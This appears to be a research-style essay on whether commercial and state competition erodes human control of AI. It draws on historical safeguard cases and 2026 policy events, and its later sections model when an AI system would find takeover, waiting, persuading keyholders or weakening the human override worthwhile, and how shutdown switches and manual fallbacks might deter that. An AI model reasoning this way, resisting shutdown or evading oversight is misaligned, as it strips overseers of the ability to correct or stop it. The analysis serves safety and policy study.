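*Takeover Not Required*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as the view of a single author, describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team study every recommendation before acting on it. The other follows the recommendations blindly and so makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day. If the AI trades better than people, the second firm earns far more. The author expects the same to happen wherever AI works well, and concludes that AI systems won't need to seize the power grid or the financial system because people will hand over control.

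The evidence that competition removes deliberate inefficiency is mixed even in trading, where speed earns money immediately. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million unintended orders in 45 minutes. Knight lost about $460 million, needed a rescue by other investors within days, and merged with a competitor the following year. A federal rule adopted in 2010 requires every broker with access to an exchange to have automatic limits that block oversized or plainly mistaken orders, and Knight was the first firm the regulator penalised under it. Competition has largely removed the person who reads each trade, but the automatic limits remain because brokers cannot lawfully drop them.

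Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a more general version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, traits that pass from one generation to the next, and differences in how well variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions. Developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and make more copies of those that customers prefer. If companies prefer agents that finish a job without stopping to ask permission, such agents multiply, even if nobody intends to make AI less controllable. He also expects selection to favour selfish and deceptive systems.

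Whether competition removes deliberate inefficiency depends on who does the selecting. Farmers have bred cattle to be docile for thousands of years, and buyers and regulators could similarly refuse agents that act without permission. Hendrycks accepts that people can change the outcome, and proposes limiting what AI agents may do and creating institutions that reward cooperation. But buyers can select only for traits they can observe. A farmer can see whether a bull is dangerous, but a buyer would still accept an agent that hid its disobedience.

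### Does withdrawal get harder?

*Takeover Not Required* also claims that each generation of AI is harder to withdraw than the last. If adopting AI lets a hospital save 200 lives a week instead of 100, then proposing to remove it means proposing to let 100 patients a week die. The old level of service is no longer acceptable once people know a better one is possible. A MIRI author gives a historical example. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. After critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

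The earlier rule for suspending a dangerous system, q > D/H, shows what this claim requires. If dependence raises the cost of disruption, D, from $10 billion to $40 billion while the possible harm, H, stays at $100 billion, the threshold for suspension rises from 10% to 40%. But a more capable system can usually do more harm, and if H also quadrupled, the threshold would stay at 10%. The claim therefore holds only if dependence grows faster than the danger, or if people see the cost of withdrawal much more clearly than the danger. MIRI's author expects the latter, because reasonable-sounding experts will always be available to say that one more step is safe.

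People sometimes withdraw a technology they rely on. In March 2019, within days of the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, regulators around the world grounded every plane of that model. The decision was easier because fewer than 400 were in service, 346 people had died, and airlines had other aircraft to fly. An AI system that ran most hospitals would have no substitute unless somebody had kept one.

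### How large a handicap can a firm carry?

Suppose a cautious firm and a careless rival start at the same size, and the rival grows by a fraction g more each year. After t years, the cautious firm's size relative to its rival is

(1 + g)^(−t)

and it halves every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Rival's extra growth per year | Time for relative size to halve | Relative size after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
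| 0.1% | 693 years | 99% |
| 2% | 35 years | 82% |
| 5% | 14 years | 61% |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 16% |
| 100% | 1 year | 0.1% |

A cautious firm whose safeguards add 2% to its costs has time to wait for a major failure to ruin its careless competitor, or for legislators to impose the same cost on everyone. If the safeguards add 20%, the firm may be too small to matter before legislators can act.

How much a fallback slows a firm's growth depends on its profit margin. If a firm makes a 10% profit and grows 10% a year by reinvesting it, a fallback costing 1% of revenue uses up a tenth of the profit and cuts growth to 9%. A rival of the same size without a fallback would then take about 76 years to become twice as large as the firm. A supermarket with a 2% margin would lose half its profit to a fallback costing the same share of revenue, and might struggle to find investors.

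Requiring a person to approve every transaction is a much greater competitive disadvantage than keeping manual fallbacks, and it grows as the AI improves, as in the insurance example. Competition should therefore remove routine human approval long before it removes manual fallbacks.

Many of the services that most need fallbacks have no direct competitors. Most households can't choose another water company, so a utility can pass the cost of a fallback on to its customers if the regulator agrees. In these services, the danger is that a budget cut will remove the fallback.

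### The navigation system America switched off

LORAN-C was a network of American land-based radio transmitters. Receivers on ships and aircraft compared the arrival times of signals from several stations to work out their position, usually to within a few hundred metres. GPS later did this far more accurately, anywhere in the world, and most users switched to it. But GPS signals are so weak at ground level that a small jammer can drown them out. LORAN's signals were much stronger and used a very different frequency, so it was well suited as a backup.

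An expert panel led by Bradford Parkinson, the first director of the GPS programme, unanimously recommended upgrading LORAN for this purpose. The Department of Homeland Security agreed in February 2008. A year later, the new administration called the system obsolete and proposed closing it, expecting to save $190 million over five years. The Coast Guard switched off most of the transmitters on 8 February 2010.

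The argument over a replacement has continued since. In 2018 Congress required the government to set up a land-based backup for GPS timing within two years if money was available, but the two years passed without one. A 2019 study for the National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that losing GPS would cost the United States about $1 billion a day. At $38 million a year, LORAN would have paid for itself if it had prevented one day of those losses every 26 years, but it could have done so only if users had kept receivers for it.

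The government closed LORAN although no rival forced it to. Users had moved to GPS, and officials saw a service that cost money and had few users left. Any backup looks like that while the main system works. South Korea, where North Korean jamming has repeatedly disrupted GPS for ships and aircraft, decided to build an upgraded version of LORAN.

### The return of paper ballots

American election officials moved away from a manual method and later returned to it. After the disputed 2000 presidential election, Congress gave states more than $3 billion to improve elections, and many counties bought touchscreen machines that kept no paper record.

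In November 2006, about 18,000 electronic ballots in Sarasota County, Florida, roughly 15% of those cast, showed no vote in a congressional race decided by 369 votes. Officials had no paper to recount, so nobody could establish what those voters had wanted. The next year, Florida passed a law that returned most voters to paper. Russian attempts to get into election systems in 2016 gave other states another reason to use paper, and Congress provided $380 million for election security in 2018. The share of votes with a paper record rose from about 80% in 2016 to about 98% in 2024.

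Most places still count paper ballots by machine, but people can recount them by hand or check a sample, so the paper works as a fallback without slowing down every vote. Counties also risked little by making the change, because voters don't move to another county for faster results. The case shows that people can restore a manual method after a failure, but not whether such a method survives commercial pressure.

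### Bank capital

Banks compete, and for more than a century they cut their safety margins. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, who absorb losses before depositors do. Holding more capital makes a bank safer, but bankers regard it as more expensive than borrowing. Around 1840, American banks funded roughly half their assets with capital. By the 1940s the share was 6% to 8%.

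Competition was only one of the causes. Until the 1930s, shareholders of a failed national bank could lose their investment and owe up to the same amount again. The government abolished that liability and introduced deposit insurance, so depositors had less reason to care whether their bank was safe.

In the 1980s American regulators wanted banks to hold more capital, and the banks complained that this would help Japanese competitors that held less. So the regulators negotiated a common minimum. In 1988 supervisors from twelve countries agreed in Basel that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. After the financial crisis of 2008, they raised the minimum for the most reliable kind of capital from 2% to 4.5% and added a buffer of 2.5%.

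Banks have fought the details ever since. In 2023 American regulators proposed changes that would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by about 19%. After a long industry campaign, the Federal Reserve official in charge said in September 2024 that he would reduce the increase to 9%. The rules have lasted for decades despite such campaigns, but the industry lobbies constantly and the taxpayers who benefit rarely think about them.

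### What keeps a costly safeguard alive

| Case | Does a rule bind all rivals? | Was there a visible failure? | Who bears the loss? | Organised supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LORAN-C | No | No national loss of GPS | Users across the economy | Few | Removed |
| Paper ballots | Within each state that requires them | Yes, Sarasota in 2006 | Candidates and voters | Candidates, computer scientists, campaigners | Returned |
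| Bank capital | Yes, since 1988 | Yes, especially 2008 | Shareholders, then often taxpayers | Mostly regulators | Survives under pressure |

A rule that binds every firm seems to matter most where firms compete directly, because it stops a safeguard from putting any one firm at a disadvantage. Such rules tend to follow a visible failure. Liability gives a firm a reason to be careful even without a rule, as it did for bank shareholders before the 1930s, but it works poorly when the loss is more than the firm can pay. An organised group that benefits from a safeguard keeps it in place after the public has forgotten the failure, as unions have done for second pilots and second train crew members.

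These three cases can't prove a general law, since other examples might point elsewhere. They do suggest what to look for in AI.

### AI companies in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it rewrote that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The competition argument predicts this change, since a company without a lead loses most by stopping alone.

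In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a visible failure for the industry. In September Anthropic's chief executive cited the incident in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) as one of two reasons to slow the improvement of AI. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Employees had also called for restraint in the *Pacing the Frontier* letter.

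OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. The company also suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that pacing development has real drawbacks but said that competitive pressure should not justify recklessness.

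On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as calling the delay substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but the rise doesn't show that investors approved of the delay, because Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) dates the essay announcing it to Monday night, after the market had closed.

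The delay seems smaller when compared with how much the work has sped up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, even if the company stopped all work for six weeks, it would advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it did before.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each leading model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this almost laughably inadequate. If AI needed six more generations to reach a dangerous level, an assumption he calls optimistic, the waits would delay that point by at most 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days per model, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by 12 to 18 months.

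The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, kept releasing advanced models after their leaders had called for a slowdown. The companies have shown that they will accept delays of weeks, but none has yet shown that it would let a rival overtake it.

### From promises to common rules

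On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and give oversight to an independent board committee. The accord covers several direct rivals, which Anthropic's own policy could not do. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose an undemanding auditor and still say it had complied.

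OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building a more powerful system. The limits could rise as safeguards improved or as people became more capable. The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor what a model does.

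Companies would need a shared measure of capability to know when they had reached a threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but further training can make a model much better at acting on its own while hardly changing its perplexity. A limit based mainly on perplexity would therefore be easy to get around.

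OpenAI argues for common standards on the grounds that competition discourages caution. It says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that shared rules would let developers be careful without falling behind. American banks made a similar complaint about capital requirements in the 1980s, and the Basel agreement addressed it by setting a common minimum.

Competition law may stop companies from agreeing on a speed limit, since it generally forbids rivals to restrict output together. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Altman thinks companies needn't wait for an exemption to start on measures such as independent audits.

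Amodei now wants mandatory rules because he thinks a single company that ignored self-regulation could endanger the public (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*). He would let regulators block the training or use of models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, and would not exempt companies from liability for damage. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

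Critics quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* worry that tighter regulation would restrict competition and favour established companies. They may be right, but favouring those companies could also help the rules last, because it would give an organised group a reason to defend them. The companies might defend a version of the rules that protects their market share better than it protects the public.

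The companies that would have to obey such rules have so far written most of the detailed proposals. That may change in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

### Rivalry between states

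A government can force every company in its territory to accept the same inefficiency, but no one can force every government to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. A government that believes this will hesitate to impose any rule that slows its own companies by more than their lead over those states.

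A simple calculation shows when a state would accept a limit. Suppose it gets 8 if both sides slow down, 4 if both race, 6 if it races while the other slows down, and 0 if it slows down alone. If q is the probability that the other side will really slow down, joining in is better when

8q > 6q + 4(1 − q)

which means q must be above two-thirds. Inspections could raise a state's confidence to that level. But if racing alone were worth 9, the state would do better by racing whatever the other side did. Inspections would then help only if they led to penalties that made cheating less attractive.

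Arms control has sometimes worked and sometimes failed. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each sent inspectors to watch the other do it. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons did not provide for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after signing it. Human control over AI looks more like the biological weapons case. Inspectors might count the chips in a large data centre, but if they found that a command system required a person to approve every strike, a software update could remove that requirement after they left.

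After a summit in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The channel could help officials avoid blaming each other for an attack by an AI system. The agreement does not limit AI development in either country.

The larger a country's lead in AI, the longer it can pause development without falling behind, and chip exports can shrink that lead. For this reason, Amodei wants to combine pacing with strict export controls. Commercial interests favor selling more chips. Lau and colleagues report that the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. Members of Congress from both parties now want tighter restrictions.

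Some military decisions have to be made too quickly for a person to approve them. A missile flying at 900 metres a second hits a ship 22 seconds after the ship detects it 20 kilometres away. If a sailor needs 30 seconds to approve a response, a navy that insisted on approval would lose ships. But a state has a reason to keep people in charge of nuclear launches whatever its rivals do, because it may destroy itself if it launches on a false alarm.

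Manual fallbacks don't require a treaty either. A country whose power grid can run without AI is harder to attack even if every other country neglects its own fallbacks, so it doesn't need to inspect other countries.

### When resilience wins customers and wars

Competition can also reward caution. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that countries and firms should aim for the largest benefit from AI after subtracting losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. He compares developing advanced AI to a sprint, followed by a marathon in which the runners carry the burden of their own failures. A country or firm that starts the marathon later but with fewer failures might therefore win it.

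Suppose a careless firm gains 10 units a year from AI but loses 4 to failures, for a net gain of 6. A careful firm starts two years later and gains only 9 because it pays for fallbacks, but it loses just 1, for a net gain of 8. Its total gains catch up eight years after the careless firm started. If each firm loses half as much to failures, the net gains are 8 and 8.5, and catching up takes 34 years. Jackson similarly concludes that resilience matters more as failures become more severe and spread more easily between systems, while in milder futures it may only protect profit margins.

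The careful firm also has to survive until the failures happen. If a major failure has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is an 82% chance of none in ten years. A careful firm whose rivals started at the same size and grew 5% a year faster would by then be 61% of their size, and its managers might have lost their jobs for wasting money. A firm benefits from caution more reliably when failures are small and frequent than when they are rare and disastrous, because customers and investors see the difference it makes every year.

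Amodei describes another way competition can reward caution, which he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, and the approach works only for practices that outsiders can see. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to have this influence, which encourages others to race as well.

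Resilience gives a firm or a country a competitive advantage only when careless rivals suffer more from their failures than it does. A bank whose AI fails loses customers to a bank with trained staff and working fallbacks. If a careless developer lost control of an AI system that then took over, the developer's careful competitors would lose everything too, so their caution would give them no advantage.

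## Would these measures deter an AI system from seeking control?

A company's own caution can't protect it from a takeover that begins at a careless rival, so it would help if AI systems had reason not to attempt one. As the earlier comparison of takeover with compliance showed, an attempt stops being worthwhile when success is too unlikely or winning would be too destructive. Whether manual fallbacks and shutdown switches create those conditions depends on what people would actually do in a crisis and what the system expects them to do.

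### Keeping recovery possible

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes the most direct argument that these measures could deter an AI system from seeking control. He uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. People need a plan for stopping the system and recovering afterwards if regaining control is extremely costly, but no plan will help if it is impossible, so they have to act beforehand. Gruetzemacher calls this preparation resilience, and its main purpose is to turn impossible cases into extremely costly ones.

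He gives two examples of what this might require. Robots would need regular permission to keep working, sent as a coded message from equipment that people control, and the robots' hardware would enforce this so that no software could override it. In an emergency, people could then stop the robots by no longer sending permission, without having to find and disable each one.

If permission lasts a month between messages, a hostile system might be able to use the robots for up to 30 days, but shortening that to an hour means an ordinary network fault could halt every robot in a hospital within hours. Whoever holds the signing keys controls whether the robots can run, so several people should have to approve any change to the keys.

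The other requirement is that people keep a physical way to shut down large power systems quickly, one that nobody could bypass through a network. Restarting them would require two people to prove their identity on site. A switch at the utility would not be enough, because many data centres have their own batteries and turbines.

Gruetzemacher admits that both examples need much more technical detail. Both depend on the assumption that systems now considered secure would also withstand a superintelligent attacker. He doesn't know which organisation could draw up the full list of requirements, many of which would achieve little unless most countries adopted them. He also leaves out how people would detect and confirm a loss of control, which is a serious gap because officials have to do both before they can use a switch.

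He may be right that resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development, but it is still difficult. California's utility bill stalled, and the United States closed its backup for GPS to save $190 million.

### Safeguards that rest on physical limits

Researchers at RAND suggest that some safeguards might hold even against a system far more intelligent than its designers, because intelligence doesn't remove the limits of computation, information and physics. Geist and Moon set out to identify such limits in a 2025 working paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*. Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarise a RAND report that builds on this work in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*. They present the idea as a hypothesis and don't claim that a perfect defence is possible.

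In their example, an AI adversary called AIvan tries to read a secret message from Alice to Bob. As they assume AIvan is more capable, up to inventing new physics, the defenders add protection. The defenders take the keys offline, shield the equipment against stray radio signals and adopt codes designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, which nobody can break through intelligence alone.

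Suppose Alice wants to send the word NO. She and Bob share a secret list of random numbers, and she moves each letter forward by the next number on the list, returning to A after Z. Shifts of 10 and 22 turn NO into XK. But shifts of 17 and 22 turn GO into XK, and for every other two-letter message some pair of shifts gives the same result. If the numbers are truly random and Alice never reuses them, someone who intercepts the letters can learn only the length of the message from them. The spring-loaded speed limiter is a mechanical counterpart.

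Somebody must still hold the list, and an AI system might persuade that person to hand it over. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and may expose the attempt, especially if several people must agree. Suppose a system has to persuade three people, each has a 30% chance of giving in, and half of those who refuse report the attempt. If they decide independently, the chance that all three give in is only 2.7%, and the chance that at least one reports the attempt is 73%. But nobody knows the real figures, and an argument that works on one colleague may work on the others.

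Hardening can still deter an AI system even if takeover remains possible. If a takeover plan has five steps that must all work, and each has a 95% chance, the plan succeeds 77% of the time. If safeguards cut the chance to 85% per step, it succeeds 44% of the time. In the earlier example, takeover was the better choice for the AI when its chance of success was above 60%, so this modest change would make compliance the better choice. This calculation assumes that no single flaw lets the AI complete several steps at once.

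Critics have good reason to doubt that the hypothesis will hold in practice. Human attackers have already defeated many safeguards of the kinds RAND recommends. There is also a great deal to protect, including water, weapons, vehicles and laboratories. Protecting it all could take longer than AI takes to become dangerous. Gruetzemacher warns that a programme designed to stop only human attackers might not go far enough.

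Hardening infrastructure still seems worth trying because it protects people no matter who built the hostile system, even a developer that ignored every safety rule. It also protects them from criminals and foreign governments. An attacker who eventually gets through may take longer and leave more traces, which gives people a chance to respond.

### When would officials shut everything down?

Suppose officials suspect that an AI system is out of control, and that they could stop it by shutting down data centres, networks and part of the power grid. As with suspending a single model, they should act when qH is greater than D, where q is now the probability of a disaster, H its harm and D the damage from the shutdown. If H is 1,000 and D is 200, they need to be more than 20% confident that a disaster is coming. If manual fallbacks cut the damage to 50, because hospitals and waterworks can carry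 on without their networks, the threshold falls to 5%.

That assumes the shutdown works. If it works only with probability e, the condition becomes qeH > D:

| Damage from the shutdown | Chance that it works | Confidence officials need |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 20% |
| 50 | 100% | 5% |
| 200 | 50% | 40% |
| 50 | 50% | 10% |
| 200 | 15% | No level is enough |
| 50 | 15% | 33% |

Manual fallbacks and shutdown capacity therefore depend on each other. A reliable off switch is of little use if using it would be nearly as bad as the disaster it is meant to prevent, and a country that can manage without its AI systems still needs a way to stop them. The global internet shutdown that Vermeer examined belongs near the bottom of the table.

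Gruetzemacher similarly argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they expect the harm from it to be manageable. He suggests using each level of response once an incident has done about as much damage as the response would.

That rule could make officials wait too long, because it counts damage already done instead of damage still to come. If an incident does 1 unit of damage by the end of the first day and the total doubles every day, the total passes 50 on the seventh day and 200 on the ninth. Fallbacks would bring the decision forward by two days, but officials who acted on the damage they expected might stop the system in the first week.

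A low threshold also means more mistakes. If officials act whenever they are 5% confident, 19 out of 20 shutdowns will be unnecessary. On these figures the policy only breaks even, because the 20 shutdowns do as much damage (1,000) as the one disaster they prevent. An official who has blacked out half the country unnecessarily is unlikely to be allowed to order another shutdown, so most will wait for more confidence than the calculation requires.

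### What deterrence requires

Gruetzemacher expects these measures to deter AI systems as well as help people recover. They can deter a system only if it knows about them, believes that people will use them, weighs the costs roughly as the theory assumes, and cannot remove them first.

The AI system's knowledge of the measures is the easiest condition to meet. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that developers train AI on public discussions of how to counter it. A system will probably know that a law requires manual fallbacks, but perhaps not whether they work. Suppose an attempted takeover is worthwhile to the system only if its chance of success is above 60%. If the real chance is 40% but the system estimates 70%, it will try and probably fail, causing damage that better information would have prevented. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes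 the general problem that agents uncertain of one another's capabilities and aims can end up in damaging conflicts they could have avoided. Utilities could publish the results of their drills without disclosing the weak points the drills revealed.

Gruetzemacher also counts on uncertainty to discourage a system from planning a takeover. But uncertainty alone wouldn't deter a system that maximises expected value. If it thinks its chance of success is equally likely to be 50% or 90%, it will behave just as it would if it were sure of 70%. Extra uncertainty deters such a system only if it lowers the average estimate. Uncertainty alone could deter a risk-averse system, but nobody can count on an AI system being risk-averse.

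Convincing an AI system that people would order a shutdown is harder than making a shutdown possible. Suppose a takeover would succeed unless people shut the system down, and a shutdown order works 80% of the time. If the system thinks there is a 30% chance that people would give the order, it puts its chance of success at 76%. If people have fallbacks and the system thinks the chance is 70%, its estimate drops to 44%, even though the shutdown equipment is the same.

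A similar difficulty arises in a proposal for deterrence between states, in which each threatens to disable a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a paper by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat isn't credible. It says that neither the United States nor its rival could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify a war. A government could disable data centres on its own soil more easily, since it can send people to the building. But its information would be equally doubtful, and most of the damage would fall on its own voters.

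Practising a shutdown makes the threat of one more believable. A government that has shut down a region's data centres in an exercise, while hospitals kept working, has given better evidence of its intentions than one that has only passed a law allowing it to. OpenAI's pause in September is some evidence that a company will stop its own work even when that puts it at a disadvantage, though pausing training is much easier than cutting off a country's networks.

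Deterrence assumes that an AI system weighs what it could lose, and that assumption may be wrong. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* doubts that an uncontrolled and highly capable AI would respond to threats as a state does, and says that sanctions, legal liability and even military force might lose their effect once it had secured its own computing power and energy. This doubt is most convincing for a system that has already escaped, because one still running in a company's data centre has more to lose.

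There is also little evidence about how AI systems would respond to the prospect of being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that both the informal and the mathematical arguments that resistance to shutdown leads to existential risk need substantial further assumptions and evidence. If the paper is right, there may be fewer dangerous systems to deter than many people fear, but the lack of evidence also makes it hard to be confident that deterrence would work on a dangerous system. The paper also finds that technical methods for making AI accept shutdown considerably reduce its performance. A manual fallback costs money but doesn't make the model less capable.

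An AI system might remove these measures first. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that the human power to override a system hinders almost any goal the system treats as settled, even a benevolent one, and that weakening this power through influence may be more attractive than using force. Clark concedes that the argument establishes an incentive but doesn't predict what a system will do. The argument also doesn't apply to a system that is unsure of its goals or expects human correction to improve its work, since such a system may do better by leaving the override in place.

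Clark argues that a system that cared about the welfare of a billion people would still count harm to a dozen officials as a very small loss, so its benevolence would give those officials little protection. This is a reason to spread control of the override across many people in different organisations, as IANA does with the keys to the internet's address book.

### Would a patient system simply wait?

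An AI system that can't take control today might do better to comply until people have forgotten how to manage without it. Companies would meanwhile phase out their manual operators and remove manual controls such as valve handles, without the system having to do anything.

Mohseni distinguishes three hopes for a lasting partnership between people and much more capable AI: that people will stay needed, that they will stay in charge, and that the AI will care about them. Deterrence depends on the first two. If people are needed less each year, a deterrent that works in 2027 may stop working by 2035 without anyone deciding to give it up.

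Waiting is also risky for the system, because developers replace their models. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of taking over now and would have a 95% chance in five years, but each year there is a 30% chance that its developer replaces it. It has only a 17% chance of lasting five years, so waiting gives it about a 16% chance of success. It would do better to act now or give up on taking over. This argument fails if its successor would pursue the same goals, since the successor could carry on waiting in its place.

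An AI system gains nothing by waiting if people keep their skills. If a utility ran a drill every month and published how long its crews took to regain control, people could see whether their leverage was shrinking while there was still time to act. Even a deterrent that lasts only ten years gives researchers that much more time to work on alignment.

### Would leverage provoke an early attempt?

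The threat of replacement may make a system act sooner. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that systems that expect a successor soon, perhaps a better aligned one, may take significant risks.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out a simple version. A system earns a reward of 1 in each period while it runs, and values each period's reward at a fraction γ of the one before. While it complies, people switch it off for good with probability s in each period. The value of complying is then

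1 / (1 − γ(1 − s))

Alternatively, it can take control at once. It then loses K and the first period's reward, but nobody can switch it off afterwards. A takeover that is certain to succeed is therefore worth γ/(1 − γ) − K, which is 99 − K when γ is 0.99.

Saklakov assumes that takeover always succeeds. The last column below drops this assumption and shows how likely success must be for takeover to be worth attempting, if the attempt uses up nothing of value and failure has a value of zero.

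| Chance of shutdown per period while complying | Value of complying | A certain takeover pays if it costs less than | A free but uncertain takeover pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Never pays | Never pays |
| 0.1% | 91 | 8 | 92% |
| 1% | 50 | 49 | 51% |
| 10% | 9 | 90 | 9% |

If people often switch off obedient systems, trying to take control becomes worthwhile for a system even when it would probably fail. With a 10% chance of shutdown per period, a system would try even if its chance of success were one in ten.

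Shutdown would deter an AI system best if it depended on the system's behaviour, with people nearly certain to stop a system that tried to take control and very unlikely to stop one that didn't. Saklakov's model instead uses a single chance of shutdown, which applies however well the system behaves. Keeping the capacity to shut systems down is compatible with making shutdown depend on behaviour, because people don't have to use that capacity often.

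A promise to leave a well-behaved AI system running is hard to make believable. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) discusses commitment problems, in which cooperation fails because the parties can't make credible threats or promises. A developer may make the promise sincerely and then replace the system because a newer one is cheaper. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This might reassure a system that cared about its own survival, but not one that had to be running to pursue its goal.

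The same paper notes that peace between great powers may depend on avoiding abrupt shifts in power, and new safeguards can cause such a shift. Suppose a government announces that from 2029 every robot will need human permission to run. A system with a 70% chance of seizing control now and a 40% chance afterwards has a reason to act before 2029. It would be safer to put such measures in place before any system is capable of a takeover, and to publicise them once they work.

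Saklakov also shows that there is no stable peace if a system would lose nothing by attempting a takeover and both sides know it, because people will want to shut the system down before it acts. His model represents an aligned system as one that would lose an enormous amount from confrontation, and alignment would have this effect even without a shutdown switch.

### What if people hand over control?

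Deterrence has no effect on a system that never attempts a takeover, and people may hand over control without one, as *Takeover Not Required* predicts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts handing over control as a catastrophe only when people permanently lose their influence over the future and have no realistic way to restore it. Until then, they may still have the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

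Gruetzemacher calls this slow capture and places it among accidental losses of control, for which he recommends circuit breakers, automatic interventions like those that halt stock trading during a crash. They suit a sudden failure, but when a government department loses its last few experts over 15 years, no single event would trigger one.

Manual fallbacks are more useful here. Each drill tests whether an organisation could still replace its AI system, and a failed drill gives managers a reason to hire and train people before the ability is gone. But drills can't make anyone want to take a service back. If voters and managers prefer the results they get from AI, they will keep using it even though they could replace it.

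### What remains if deterrence fails

RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* examines which "no regret" investments would benefit society whether or not a new risk appears, and finds that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it starts. Of the measures discussed here, manual fallbacks come closest to being a "no regret" investment. A hospital that can work without its network is better prepared for ransomware, storms and faulty updates, even if no AI system ever attempts a takeover.

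Fallbacks and switches also make a takeover less likely to succeed, and fallbacks give people more time after they have stopped one. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops a system from acting freely, from neutralisation, which removes it. If people reconnect their networks before they have removed the system, it can act freely again.

Neutralising an AI system could take months. Suppose a shutdown causes losses of 20 units a week without fallbacks and 5 with them. Over ten weeks, the losses total 200 units without fallbacks and 50 with them, the two figures in the earlier calculation. If the search for remaining copies takes twice as long, the totals are 400 and 100. The country without fallbacks will be under far more pressure to reconnect before the search is finished.

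The robot and power station requirements are harder to justify without the takeover risk because they create new dangers. Someone who stole the signing keys could halt every robot in a country, and a fault in a rapid shutdown device could cause a blackout. Governments would have to believe that the danger from AI outweighs these new ones, whereas teaching a crew to run its pumps by hand can be justified without that belief.
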